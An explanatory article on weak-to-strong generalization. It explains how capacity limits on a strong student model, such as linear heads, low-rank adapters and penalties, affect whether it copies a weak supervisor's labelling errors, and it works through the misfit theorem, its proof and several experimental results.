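# Limiting what a strong student can learn from a weak supervisor's errors

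## What does it mean to limit a student, and why try it?

Most machine learning systems learn from labelled examples, such as product reviews that somebody has marked as favourable or unfavourable. Labels usually contain some mistakes, which are a particular problem when the source of the labels is less capable than the model learning from them. For example, a large language model might know enough to tell whether a long program is safe to run when the person judging it does not. A model trained on that person's verdicts can learn the task, but it can also learn the person's mistakes, and the labels don't show which verdicts are wrong.

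Researchers call the less capable source the supervisor (or teacher) and the more capable model the student. One proposed defence against the supervisor's mistakes is a capacity limit, which restricts how far training can change the student. Researchers can freeze most of the student's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), allow only changes of a simple form, or penalise large weights. They hope that the student can still learn the task, because pretraining on a huge body of text has already supplied most of what it needs, while the supervisor's mistakes are more complicated and take more capacity to fit. Whether this holds depends on the mistakes as well as the student, and it can fail.

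### A small model in the supervisor's place

The worrying case is people supervising a model much more capable than themselves. This is hard to study directly because nobody has the correct answers to check the model against. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed a substitute experiment in which a small language model represents the human supervisor and a large one represents the superhuman system, on tasks where the experimenters do have the answers. The procedure, developed at OpenAI, is as follows.

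1. Split a dataset in half, keeping related questions on the same side. Finetune (that is, train further) a small pretrained model on the first half with its correct labels. This model is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor answer the questions in the second half. Its answers, some of them wrong, are the weak labels. On the language tasks they are probabilities, so a label might be "0.8 yes" instead of a flat "yes".
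3. Finetune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the student, and the finetuning never shows it a correct label.
4. Finetune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, a measure of what the student could do with good supervision.

The experimenters then score all three models on fresh questions, against the correct answers. Burns and colleagues ran this on 22 language datasets, which they converted to yes-or-no questions, on chess puzzles, and on the human preference comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. In the standard version, step 3 adjusts every weight in the student, which is full finetuning. A capacity limit changes step 3 and leaves the supervisor alone. (It may also lower the score that the student could reach on correct labels, so the choice of ceiling matters.)

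The usual summary of the outcome is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 70% of the test questions right and the ceiling model gets 90%. A student that gets 80% has recovered 10 of the 20 available points, so its PGR is 0.5. The PGR would be 1 at 90% and 0 at 70%. A student can also do worse than its supervisor, and at 68% its PGR would be −0.1.

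The ratio can mislead when the gap is small. If the ceiling were 72% instead of 90%, one extra point of accuracy would raise the PGR by 0.5, and much of the apparent progress could be noise. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, left four of its 25 datasets out of the comparison because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly on them, leaving no gap to recover.

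Plain full finetuning gives a positive PGR in most of these experiments. When a GPT-2-level supervisor labelled data for GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap on the language tasks, but closer to 10% on the preference comparisons. So students usually outperform their supervisors, but much of their ability goes unused. That shortfall is the practical reason for trying limits, along with many other remedies.

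Researchers still use PGR to measure success. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues paired a supervisor of half a billion parameters with a student of four billion. Two researchers spent a week tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plainer account of the same work, adds that the agents' most effective method brought no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on a production model. A high PGR on one pair of models and one dataset does not show that the method will work on others.

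### Copying without memorising

Training in step 3 rewards the student for matching the weak labels, but a student that matched them perfectly would not improve on its supervisor. Agreement is the share of test inputs on which the student and supervisor give the same answer. At 100% agreement, the student is right exactly where the supervisor is right, so their accuracies are equal. The numerator of the PGR is then zero, and so is the PGR. This is true even on questions that neither model has seen.

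That last point distinguishes imitation from ordinary overfitting. A model that memorises has in effect stored the answers to its training questions, including any flukes, so it does badly on new ones. More data fixes this, and testing on held-out questions reveals it. An imitating student has learned how the supervisor answers in general, so it repeats the supervisor's errors on new questions of the kind the supervisor gets wrong. More weak labels make the imitation more accurate. Held-out questions won't reveal the problem if their labels also come from the supervisor, because the student's answers will closely match those labels.

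Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained simply to fit the weak labels should learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly. The damage can begin before the student has seen any example twice, and so before it could memorise by repetition. This happened in their runs with large gaps between the two models.

Agreement also shows how much the student has copied. Suppose the supervisor gets 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no test questions right, and the student agrees with it on 665 of those 700 and on 165 of the other 300. The student is then right on those 665 questions and on the 135 where it disagreed with a wrong answer, for a total of 800, or 80%, as in the earlier example. It agrees with the supervisor on 830 questions, or 83%. A student that shared only the supervisor's correct answers could agree on at most 700, so any agreement above the supervisor's own accuracy must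 come from shared mistakes, in this case at least 130 of them (the true number is 165). A student can therefore have a respectable PGR of 0.5 and still repeat more than half of its supervisor's errors.

### Random mistakes and systematic ones

A mistake is easier to copy if it follows a pattern. Suppose a supervisor labels product reviews and, one time in five, flips the label at random. Among 25 very similar favourable reviews, about five will be labelled "unfavourable", and the student cannot predict which five. The best it can do is learn the majority label, which will be wrong in fewer than one such group in 2,000. These mistakes average out unless the student memorises the individual reviews.

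A supervisor that reads too literally might mark every review containing the phrase "not bad" as unfavourable. All 25 reviews with that phrase would then carry the same wrong label. Adding more reviews would not help, because the supervisor would mislabel the phrase in those too. A student that learned the rule "not bad means unfavourable" would fit its training labels better than one that read the phrase correctly. A mistake that the student can learn to predict from the input, as it can here, is called a systematic error.

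Some errors are partly random and partly systematic. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, corrupted the training labels of a small model that picks one option from a list, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. In one version, each corrupted label became a random wrong option. In the other, it became a fixed partner of the right option, the one that models trained on clean labels most often confused with it. Both versions chose the rows to corrupt at random, so in the second only the choice of wrong label followed a pattern. With a fifth of the labels corrupted, the first version lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and the second by 7.4. These are single runs on synthetic data, and the fixed partner was also a more plausible answer than a random option, so the pattern may not explain the whole difference.

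Whether an error acts as a pattern or as noise also depends on the student. If a pseudo-random number generator picks the labels to flip, the flips follow an exact rule, but no ordinary student will find it, so for training purposes they are random. Similarly, a real pattern can be effectively random to a particular student that cannot represent it. Limiting a student's capacity might therefore turn an error that it could have learned into one that it has to treat as noise, although the labels would be no more accurate.

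Human supervisors make both random and systematic mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors when they check the work of more capable models. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* lists two separate requirements for a safe oversight scheme: sampling enough human answers to deal with noise, and being robust to systematic error.

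### Hard limits and soft limits

Hard limits make it impossible for training to produce certain students, while other limits only make some students harder to produce. The two main hard limits are the linear head and the low-rank adapter.

A linear head, or linear probe, computes an answer from the internal features of a frozen pretrained student, which are the numbers the student produces for each input. The head multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get its answer. Training changes only the head, so it can reweight the features the student already has but can't create new ones.

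Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the student rather less. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method to save memory and storage, not to deal with wrong labels. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, grids of numbers that transform one list of features into the next. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W₀ and trains a correction BA, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is called the rank. If r is 8, the correction reduces the layer's input to eight numbers and then expands them to the size of the layer's output, so whatever that layer learns from the training labels can affect its output only through those eight numbers. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered pretrained model. A higher rank allows a wider range of corrections, and at full rank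 LoRA can express roughly what full finetuning can.

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the two factors hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) numbers.

| What training can change | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|
| The full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 16,777,216 |
| A rank-8 correction to that matrix | 65,536 |
| A linear head with one output on 4,096 features | 4,097 |

The adapter has 1/256 of the matrix's parameters, and the head has about a sixteenth of the adapter's. This comparison understates the adapter's size in practice, because a model has one head but many matrices. Rank-8 corrections to 200 matrices of this size would have about 13 million parameters in total. A small parameter count also doesn't guarantee that the student will avoid learning the supervisor's errors. A linear head on 4,096 features can fit any yes-or-no labelling of 4,097 examples, including the mistakes, unless the examples' features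 happen to line up in particular ways. Even the head, the most limited of the three options, can therefore memorise a small dataset.

LoRA is also often used just to save computing resources, so it appears in experiments where nobody is studying limits. EleutherAI trained all its models with rank-8 adapters, so even the plain students it used as a baseline already had a hard limit.

Soft limits work through the training objective or the training process. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so a weight stays large only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. In linear regression, the same penalty is called ridge regression. On a linear head, it pulls the weights towards zero, where the head ignores the features. In full finetuning, the standard form pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values, so it is a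 rather indirect way of keeping a student close to where it started. Dropout switches off randomly chosen internal units at each training step and restores them all for testing, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them.

A third kind of soft limit acts on the student's predictions and doesn't constrain its weights. Burns and colleagues used a confidence loss, which replaces each weak label with a blend of that label and the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student's answer rounds to yes, and the blend is half and half, the student trains towards 0.65. This penalizes the student less for keeping its own answer when the label disagrees. Stopping training early is related to all these limits, since it restricts how long the student can learn from the labels.

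EleutherAI suggests a Bayesian way to think about such penalties. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth, because those habits generated them. A student can still learn the truth if its prior favours the truth strongly enough. A regulariser (the general term for such a penalty) acts like a prior that favours whatever is simple or already prominent in the student. Strengthening that preference helps if the correct reading of the task is prominent in the student and the supervisor's mistakes are not.

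### The same room serves both

However, a student may need the same ability to label an input correctly as to copy the supervisor's mistake on it. Suppose the supervisor in the review example takes sarcasm at face value and marks every sarcastic review as favourable. The student has to tell sarcastic reviews from sincere ones both to reproduce that error precisely and to label the reviews correctly. A limit that stops it from detecting sarcasm therefore prevents both. The "not bad" supervisor is an even harder case, because its rule is simpler than the correct one. A student that could only count favourable and unfavourable words would probably make the same mistake without being taught it.

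The trade-off is exact for a simple kind of student. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, consider squared error and a student that can represent only a fixed set of linear combinations of its features. With unlimited data, the student's error is the sum of the approximation floor, which is the error it would make even if every label were correct, and the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. Shrinking the set of combinations can only lower the inherited error and raise the floor. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two situations. The student's error is 3 when the largest part of the supervisors' error falls outside what the student can represent, and 6 when it does not. Whether the student would improve on its supervisors therefore could not have been predicted from their accuracy alone.

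A good limit, if one exists, must therefore be neither too tight nor too loose. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, find the same tension in a linear model with no penalty and no frozen weights. The student has the same capacity as the supervisor and is limited only by the number of weak labels it receives. With too few, it learns too little of the task to beat the supervisor, and with too many it also learns the supervisor's noise. The useful range depends on how noisy the supervisor's own training labels were and how the signal is spread across the features. For some combinations there are two useful ranges, and between them the student does worse than its supervisor.

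## Why can a student do better by being unable to copy its supervisor?

A small example shows how a limited student can beat a more capable one. Suppose the correct score for a product review depends on how warm its wording is (a) and on whether the product worked (b), but not on the review's length (c). Scale the three features so that each has an average square of 1, and suppose that the average product of any two is 0. The correct score is 2a + b. The supervisor gives 2.5a + b + c, so it overrates warm wording and also rewards length. Its mistake on each review is 0.5a + c, and its mean squared error is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. (The squares simply add up because the features are uncorrelated.)

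Two students now train on an unlimited supply of the supervisor's scores. One can use only a and b. Neither feature helps predict c, so its best fit to the supervisor is 2.5a + b. Its misfit, the error that remains on the supervisor's scores after training, is 1, and its error against the correct scores is 0.5² = 0.25. The other student can also use c, so it reproduces the supervisor exactly. Its misfit is 0 and its error against the correct scores is 1.25.

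On correct labels, both students would have learned 2a + b. The extra feature only lets the three-feature student copy the bonus for length. But the two-feature student still overrates warm wording, because the correct answer also depends on a.

### The misfit theorem

In the example, the limited student's error is exactly the supervisor's error minus the misfit (1.25 − 1 = 0.25). Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version:

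student's true error ≤ supervisor's true error − misfit

All three quantities are mean squared differences over the inputs. The student's true error compares the student with the truth, the supervisor's true error compares the supervisor with the truth, and the misfit compares the student with the supervisor. The theorem has three conditions:

- The functions that the student can reach form a convex set, which means that any blend of two of them, such as 30% of one plus 70% of the other, is also in the set.
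- The truth is in the set.
- Training finds the function in the set with the smallest misfit over all possible inputs, not just over a sample.

There is no condition on the supervisor, which can be any function at all.

The clearest case is a student that combines a fixed list of features and can express all of the truth that way. The supervisor's labels may include a part that no combination of those features can reproduce. That part must be error, so the student does better by leaving it out.

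The proof takes a few lines. Write t for the truth, w for the supervisor, s for the trained student and E for the average over inputs. Because the set is convex, it contains s + λ(t − s) for every λ between 0 and 1, which is the student moved a fraction λ of the way towards the truth. The student already has the smallest misfit in the set, so this move cannot reduce it:

E[(s + λ(t − s) − w)²] ≥ E[(s − w)²]

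Expanding the left side, cancelling and dividing by λ gives

2E[(t − s)(s − w)] + λE[(t − s)²] ≥ 0

This holds however small λ is, so the first term cannot be negative. Now write the supervisor's error in terms of the student:

E[(t − w)²] = E[(t − s)²] + E[(s − w)²] + 2E[(t − s)(s − w)]

The last term cannot be negative, so the supervisor's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit, which is the theorem.

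Geometrically, the student is the projection of the supervisor onto the set, the point in the set nearest the supervisor. The lines from the student to the truth and to the supervisor meet at a right angle or wider, so this is Pythagoras's theorem with an inequality. If the set contains every linear combination of some fixed features, the student can also move directly away from the truth without leaving the set. By the same argument, the last term is then zero and the gain equals the misfit exactly. This is the trade-off that Li and Cai derive, with an approximation floor of zero. They also show that an extra term generally appears when training is not a plain projection, as with a ridge penalty.

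A larger misfit means a larger improvement only if the student has fitted the labels as well as it can, so that training can't reduce the misfit any further. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) summarises the theorem roughly as larger misfit, larger improvement, but an untrained student shows why the condition is needed. In the example, an untrained student that gives every review a score of 0 has a misfit of 2.5² + 1² + 1² = 8.25 and a true error of 5. Subtracting that misfit from the supervisor's error would give −7 instead, which is impossible for a squared error.

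We also can't tell from the misfit how much error is left. The misfit is attractive as a guide when nobody has correct labels, because measuring it takes only weak ones. If the conditions hold, a misfit of 1 means that the student's error is at least 1 lower than its supervisor's, but the remaining error could be 0.25 or 25.

### Sets that are not convex

A linear head satisfies the convexity condition when its output is a plain number, because blending the outputs of two heads gives the same result as one head with blended weights. Full finetuning generally does not satisfy it, because reproducing a blend of two networks' outputs usually takes both networks. Low-rank adapters have the same problem, and the average of two rank-8 corrections can also have rank 16, which is too high for a rank-8 adapter. The theorem therefore covers only the linear head, the most restrictive of the three.

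Without convexity, the student's best fit to the supervisor's labels can be worse than the supervisor. Suppose that the truth is 0 for every input, the supervisor always answers 2, and the student can answer only 0 or 3. The student's best fit to the labels is 3, which has a squared error of 9, while the supervisor's is 4. The student could have given the correct answer, 0, but training on the weak labels led it to 3. If it could also give every answer between 0 and 3, it would choose 2 and copy the supervisor.

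A non-convex student may still succeed. Charikar and colleagues passed the output of a linear head through each of three common curved functions, and in simulations the gain still closely matched the misfit. Retraining every weight in a language model is a much larger departure from convexity, so this is weak evidence about full finetuning.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) drops both the convexity condition and the condition that the student can express the truth. Its inequality has the same form, but it averages over many possible training runs, in which both supervisor and student vary, and it adds a residual term. The residual is zero if a trained student's predictions equal the average predictions of all the supervisors that could have produced it, and the expected gain then equals the expected misfit. Nobody can compute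 that average for a real model, and although a student that matched it would have averaged out the errors peculiar to individual supervisors, it would still keep any mistake they all share.

They do show that the residual can vanish in one setting, where the supervisor is linear, the student is a much wider network with frozen random features and a trained ridge head, and there are fewer weak labels than the supervisor has input dimensions. As the student gets wider, the residual goes to zero and the misfit falls towards B(1 − γ), where B is the variance of the supervisor's predictions across training runs and γ is the number of labels per input dimension. With half as many labels as dimensions, the student removes error equal to half that variance. Widening the student makes a gain more certain but also reduces it to its minimum. The example is rather favourable to the student, because what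 all supervisors have in common is vanishingly small in this limit and nearly everything left to filter out is random variation.

Outside the convex case, how long a student trains can matter as much as which functions it can reach. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed a two-layer neural network that learns by gradient descent from a linear supervisor. They found that with plentiful data, the student corrects some of the supervisor's labels early in training, but observed that further training can undo part of the benefit. The misfit theorem doesn't capture this effect because it describes only the final best fit.

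### Imperfect features and limited labels

The other two conditions are also unrealistic. Real students can rarely express the truth exactly, and they train on a finite number of labels. Charikar and colleagues proved a second version that allows for both:

student's true error ≤ supervisor's true error − misfit + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^¼) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^¼)

In this formula, ε is the approximation floor, n is the number of weak labels, and C measures the complexity of the functions the student can choose from. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ if all outputs stay within a fixed range. Each O(·) omits a constant factor. The set of functions the student can choose from must still be convex.

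The additional terms shrink slowly. Because of the fourth root, it takes 16 times as many labels to halve the terms that depend on n. The square root makes even a small floor expensive. For unlimited labels, the steps of the proof give the allowance for the floor as

2ε + 2√(ε × supervisor's error) + 2√(ε × A)

where A is the mean squared difference between the trained student and the best student in the set. Take the supervisor's error of 1.25 from the review example, set A to 0.25, and suppose that the floor is only 0.01. The allowance is then about 0.34, or a third of the gain of 1 that the simple version would have promised. This is a worst case, and the actual loss may be much smaller. But when the misfit is small, the second version may not guarantee any improvement at all.

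The misfit in the theorem is the disagreement with the supervisor on new inputs. With finite data, this can differ from the error on the training labels, because a head that has memorised those labels has no error on them but can still disagree with the supervisor on new inputs.

A shortage of labels can itself prevent copying. In the linear model of Zeinalpour and Najafi, the student picks the smallest weights that fit all its labels. With m labels, this confines its weights to a space of m dimensions, so the student cannot reproduce the supervisor when m is less than the number of weights. The true weights will usually lie partly outside that space too. In the bound of Charikar and colleagues, having few labels only adds error, but in this model it can be why the student improves.

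### Probabilities instead of scores

Squared error suits numerical scores, but classifiers usually output probabilities and train on cross-entropy, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the right answer. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to this case. They measure misfit with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Under the same conditions as before, their inequality is:

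student's cross-entropy ≤ supervisor's cross-entropy − KL(student ‖ supervisor)

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. If the weak label is 0.9 and the student's answer is 0.5, KL(student ‖ supervisor) is about 0.51 and KL(supervisor ‖ student) is about 0.37. Ordinary training on weak labels minimises KL(supervisor ‖ student), but the inequality requires a student that minimises KL(student ‖ supervisor), so it doesn't apply to ordinary training even when the student is a linear head.

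Convexity is also harder to obtain. A linear head produces a probability by passing its output through the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the average of two such heads is generally not another such head. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train k heads on the same frozen features and blend their probabilities. This adds an error term proportional to √(c/k), where c is the number of classes, so quadrupling the number of heads halves it. Their proof also requires some regularisation to keep the heads from giving probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

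Restoring the guarantee by blending 100 heads loosens the limit, because a blend can express functions that a single head cannot, and these may include more of the supervisor's mistakes. The guarantee also concerns cross-entropy, which a student can lower without getting any more answers right, for instance by becoming less confident in its wrong ones.

It's not clear that reversing the order helps when the whole student is trained. Xu and colleagues fully finetuned students with either ordinary cross-entropy or reverse cross-entropy, which is closely related to the reversed KL divergence. They used six pairs of GPT-2 or Qwen models on each of two preference datasets. Reverse cross-entropy gave higher accuracy for all six pairs on the helpfulness dataset, but for only one on the harmlessness dataset. No difference was larger than 1.5 percentage points.

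### Does the gain match the misfit in practice?

Charikar and colleagues began with artificial data, where they knew the correct labels. A random five-layer network turned each input into 16 features, and each task was a linear function of those features. They trained a two-layer network to provide the supervisor's features and an eight-layer network to provide the student's, using 10 such tasks with 2,000 examples each, then froze both networks. For each of 100 new tasks, they trained a linear head for the supervisor on correct labels and one for the student on the supervisor's labels. On fresh data, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. They got the same result when they gave the student the true features, but in that case the two are equal by algebra, apart from sampling error, so the runs with learned features are more informative.

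Two variations show how much depends on the quality of the student's features. When the experimenters swapped the roles of the two networks, the student did worse than its supervisor by about as much as the misfit, instead of better by that amount. They then restored the original roles but cut the pretraining data to five tasks with 250 examples each. The larger network now learned worse features than the smaller one, and the student again did worse than its supervisor by about as much as the misfit. A large misfit alone therefore doesn't show whether the student has discarded the supervisor's errors or failed to learn what the supervisor got right.

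The same team also predicted chemical properties of molecules. The student was a 12-layer model pretrained for 100 epochs (passes through the data), and the supervisors were eight much smaller models pretrained for two epochs each. Again, only linear heads were trainable. The table compares the simple version of the bound with the student's actual squared error. Both are averaged over three ways of splitting each dataset, and the ranges cover the eight supervisors.

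| Dataset | Supervisor's error − misfit | Student's true error | Amount by which the true error is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop (solubility in fat) | 0.90 to 1.20 | 1.07 to 1.24 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| ESOL (solubility in water) | −0.89 to 0.49 | 1.39 to 3.44 | 1.14 to 3.43 |
| FreeSolv (energy of dissolving in water) | −0.16 to 6.76 | 3.84 to 10.45 | 0.09 to 6.53 |

Charikar and colleagues conclude that the misfit accurately describes the gain on these tasks. That seems fair for Lipop but overstated for the other two. The student's error is above the simple bound in all 24 cases, and in five of them the bound is negative. The second version of the theorem allows for additional error, so these results don't contradict the theory, but the allowance is sometimes larger than everything else in the formula. Charikar and colleagues also tested language models on scoring school essays and French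 reviews of public services, and they report that gain and misfit largely followed the same trend as in the other experiments.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the cross-entropy version with blends of 100 heads. On artificial data with 2, 10, 50 and 100 classes, gain and misfit were again nearly equal, though the match was noisier with 100 classes. They then used GPT-2 to supervise three larger models of the same family on four language datasets. Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor, and larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. The pattern was the same when AlexNet, an older image classifier, supervised two newer ones on two image datasets.

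On these real datasets, though, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of the difference to the students' features, which did not let them fit the tasks perfectly even with correct labels. Some of the misfit therefore came from the students' inability to represent the correct answers. To check this, they scored supervisor and student against the best student trained on correct labels, instead of against the labels themselves. With this target, which the student can represent, gain and misfit matched more closely.

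The link between misfit and performance across the three GPT-2 students is harder to interpret. A larger model usually has better features, so it would probably do better on these tasks whatever prevented it from copying its supervisor. A cleaner test would keep the features fixed and change only the limit on copying. Mulgund and Pabbaraju came close to this by varying the number of heads from 1 to 100 on the largest students. With more heads, the difference between misfit and gain got smaller on every dataset except ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. That supports their formula, but it doesn't mean that the student with 100 heads performed better than the student with one.

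## How much of the student's ability does a limit waste?

The misfit theorem assumes that a limited student can still express the truth. In practice, a limit usually introduces some error of its own, because a frozen model's features may lack something the task needs, and then the student makes mistakes even with perfect labels. Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how this added error compares with the supervisor's errors that it stops the student from learning.

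### The exact accounting

Li and Cai also state their trade-off as a gain, which is the supervisor's mean squared error minus the student's. For a student that can reach every linear combination of some fixed features, such as a linear head with a numerical output, it is

gain = supervisor's error outside the student's reach − approximation floor

Like the simple misfit theorem, the formula applies to any supervisor but assumes unlimited weak labels and a student that fits them as closely as it can.

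To derive it, split any function h into h_in, which is the student's best fit to h, and h_out, which is whatever the fit leaves over. Two facts about least squares do the work. The average product of an inside part and an outside part is always zero (otherwise the student could have improved its fit). And the best fit to a sum is the sum of the best fits. As before, write t for the truth, w for the supervisor, s for the trained student and E for the average over inputs, and let e be the supervisor's error, so that w = t + e. Then

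s = t_in + e_in

s − t = e_in − t_out

The student is wrong in two ways: it has absorbed the part of the supervisor's error that it can express, and it has missed the part of the truth that it can't. The average product of e_in and t_out is zero, so the squares add up:

student's error = E[e_in²] + E[t_out²]

supervisor's error = E[e_in²] + E[e_out²]

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the formula. The term E[t_out²] is the approximation floor, because a student trained on correct labels would learn t_in and miss t_out.

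A limited student can therefore be worse than its supervisor by at most the floor. If the limit keeps out every error, the student's gain over its supervisor is the supervisor's whole error minus the floor. In the earlier example, supervisors with an error of 5 produced students with errors of 3 and 6. The floor was 2, and the supervisors' error had two parts, of size 4 and 1. Filtering out the larger part gained 4 − 2 = 2, while filtering out the smaller part gained 1 − 2 = −1.

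### When the limit is too tight

Removing features increases both the part of the supervisor's error and the part of the truth that the student can't learn, so the gain depends on which part grows more.

In the review example, the correct score is 2a + b, where a is warm wording and b is whether the product worked. The supervisor gives 2.5a + b + c, where c is length. A third student that can use only a fits the supervisor's scores best with 2.5a. This removes the supervisor's error on length, but it still gives warm wording 0.5 too much weight and leaves out whether the product worked. Its error is therefore 0.5² + 1² = 1.25, the same as the supervisor's.

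| Features the student can use | What it learns | Supervisor's error kept out | Floor | Gain | Misfit | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 2.5a + b + c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| a and b | 2.5a + b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| a only | 2.5a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.25 |

Removing c (length) helps because the supervisor is wrong about length and the truth doesn't depend on it. Removing b as well prevents no further error, since the supervisor weighs b correctly, and the student loses b's contribution to the truth. The student therefore does exactly as badly under the tightest limit as with no limit.

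When features are uncorrelated, as they are here, the formula implies that dropping a feature helps if the supervisor's error in weighing it is larger than its true weight. Dropping c therefore helps, because the error is 1 and the true weight is 0. For a, the error is 0.5 and the true weight is 2, so the student does better to keep it, even though it then inherits the error. But applying this rule requires knowing the true weights.

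The misfit can't replace that knowledge. The student with only a disagrees with its supervisor more than either of the others and gains nothing. The misfit theorem doesn't apply here, because the truth is out of the student's reach. For any floor, the relation that Li and Cai derive is

gain = misfit − 2E[t(w − s)]

The last term measures how much of the truth is in the part of the labels the student failed to fit. Here that part is b + c. Its average product with the truth is 1, so the gain is 2 − 2 = 0.

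The same labels and student are compatible with very different gains. Suppose the correct score were 2a, so that b and c were both mistakes. The student's error would then be 0.25 and the supervisor's 2.25, a gain of 2. If the correct score were 2a + b + c, the two errors would be swapped and the student would be worse by 2. The misfit is 2 in all these cases, so disagreement with the supervisor doesn't prove that the student has improved on it.

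Zeinalpour and Najafi find a similar trade-off with two limits at once. In their second model, the student has more random features than the supervisor, and both the number of those features and the number of weak labels limit what it can learn. Whichever is scarcer determines how much of the supervisor's error the student filters out, while increasing the other only reduces estimation noise. When labels are scarcer, the student improves on its supervisor only if the number of labels falls within a certain range. When features are scarcer, extra labels help, but the student needs more than a certain number of features to improve on its supervisor, so a tight limit on features can prevent any improvement however many labels there are.

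### Two ceilings

PGR compares the student's gain with the gap between supervisor and ceiling, and a limit can change the ceiling. If the student is a linear head, there are two reasonable ceilings. The limited ceiling is a linear head trained on correct labels, using the same frozen features. The full ceiling is the large model finetuned on correct labels, which is the usual choice and the one *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses. Here, all of the large model's weights are trainable.

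Suppose that the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the limited student 66%, the limited ceiling 70% and the full ceiling 80% (these numbers are made up). Then

PGR against the limited ceiling = (66 − 60) / (70 − 60) = 0.6

PGR against the full ceiling = (66 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.3

Both calculations are correct. The student is 14 points below what the large model could do. Wrong labels account for 4 of those points, and the limit accounts for the other 10, which the student would lose even with perfect supervision. The 0.6 does not include those 10 points.

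Measuring a limited student against its own ceiling can reverse a comparison. If full finetuning on the same weak labels gives 68%, its PGR is 8/20 = 0.4. That looks worse than the limited student's 0.6, even though the fully finetuned student is two points more accurate. Against the full ceiling, the fully finetuned student still scores 0.4 but the limited student scores 0.3, so the order is correct. Anyone deciding whether to use a limit should therefore measure every student against the full ceiling or compare their accuracies, which gives the same ranking when the supervisor is the same.

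The limited ceiling is still useful for studying how a limit works. It shows how much the wrong labels hurt a student that is already under the limit, and so whether the limit keeps errors out. It doesn't show whether keeping them out was worth the ability the student lost. Suppose the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, and the limit is so tight that the head gets 55% whether it is trained on correct labels or weak ones. The wrong labels then do no damage, and the PGR is (55 − 60) / (55 − 60) = 1, which is a perfect score even though the student is worse than its supervisor.

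It is therefore worth checking which ceiling an experiment used. In their linear-head runs, Burns and colleagues trained only heads for both the correct and the weak labels, so the ceiling was limited, and they note that full finetuning gave better results overall. EleutherAI's ceilings are also limited in the strict sense, because those models were trained with rank-8 adapters too, although such a limit may reduce a large model's performance very little.

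The name "ceiling" can be misleading with soft limits. Li and Cai give an example in which the correct answer is 1 and a penalty makes the student answer half the value of its label. Correct labels lead it to answer 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. An incorrect label of 2 from the supervisor leads it to answer 1, which is correct. The weakly supervised student therefore beats the limited ceiling, and its PGR in terms of squared error is (1 − 0) / (1 − 0.25), or about 1.33. In this example the supervisor's overestimate happens to cancel the penalty's shrinkage, but a PGR above 1 is possible whenever a penalty pulls the student away from the correct answer and the supervisor's errors push it back.

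### Stronger, or only different?

So far "student" has meant the more capable model, but the gain formula doesn't require it to be more capable. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) say that a student can outperform its supervisor by having a better inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some answers over others. They then ask whether a student can also do so just by being bigger, without a more specialised bias or better pretraining. Their distinction suggests an objection to explanations that rely on the student being unable to express the supervisor's function. Such a student may have a different bias without being stronger, in which case its success is little evidence about whether a strong model can learn from a weak one.

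The review example is open to this objection. The supervisor uses three features and the successful student uses two, so by a simple count the student is the weaker model. We could even build a student that can only give multiples of 2a + b. Its best fit to the supervisor is 1.2 times the correct score, with an error of 0.2, which is a smaller error than any student in the table has. This student has only one adjustable number, and it does well because we built the answer into it.

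The reply is that a real student's bias comes from pretraining, which can give it better features as well as different ones. Charikar and colleagues take this view, defining weak and strong by the quality of a model's internal features. They compare the strong student to someone who speaks several languages and is learning another, and who may need only a simple new combination of things they already know. Similarly, a linear head can be a very limited learner on top of a very capable model.

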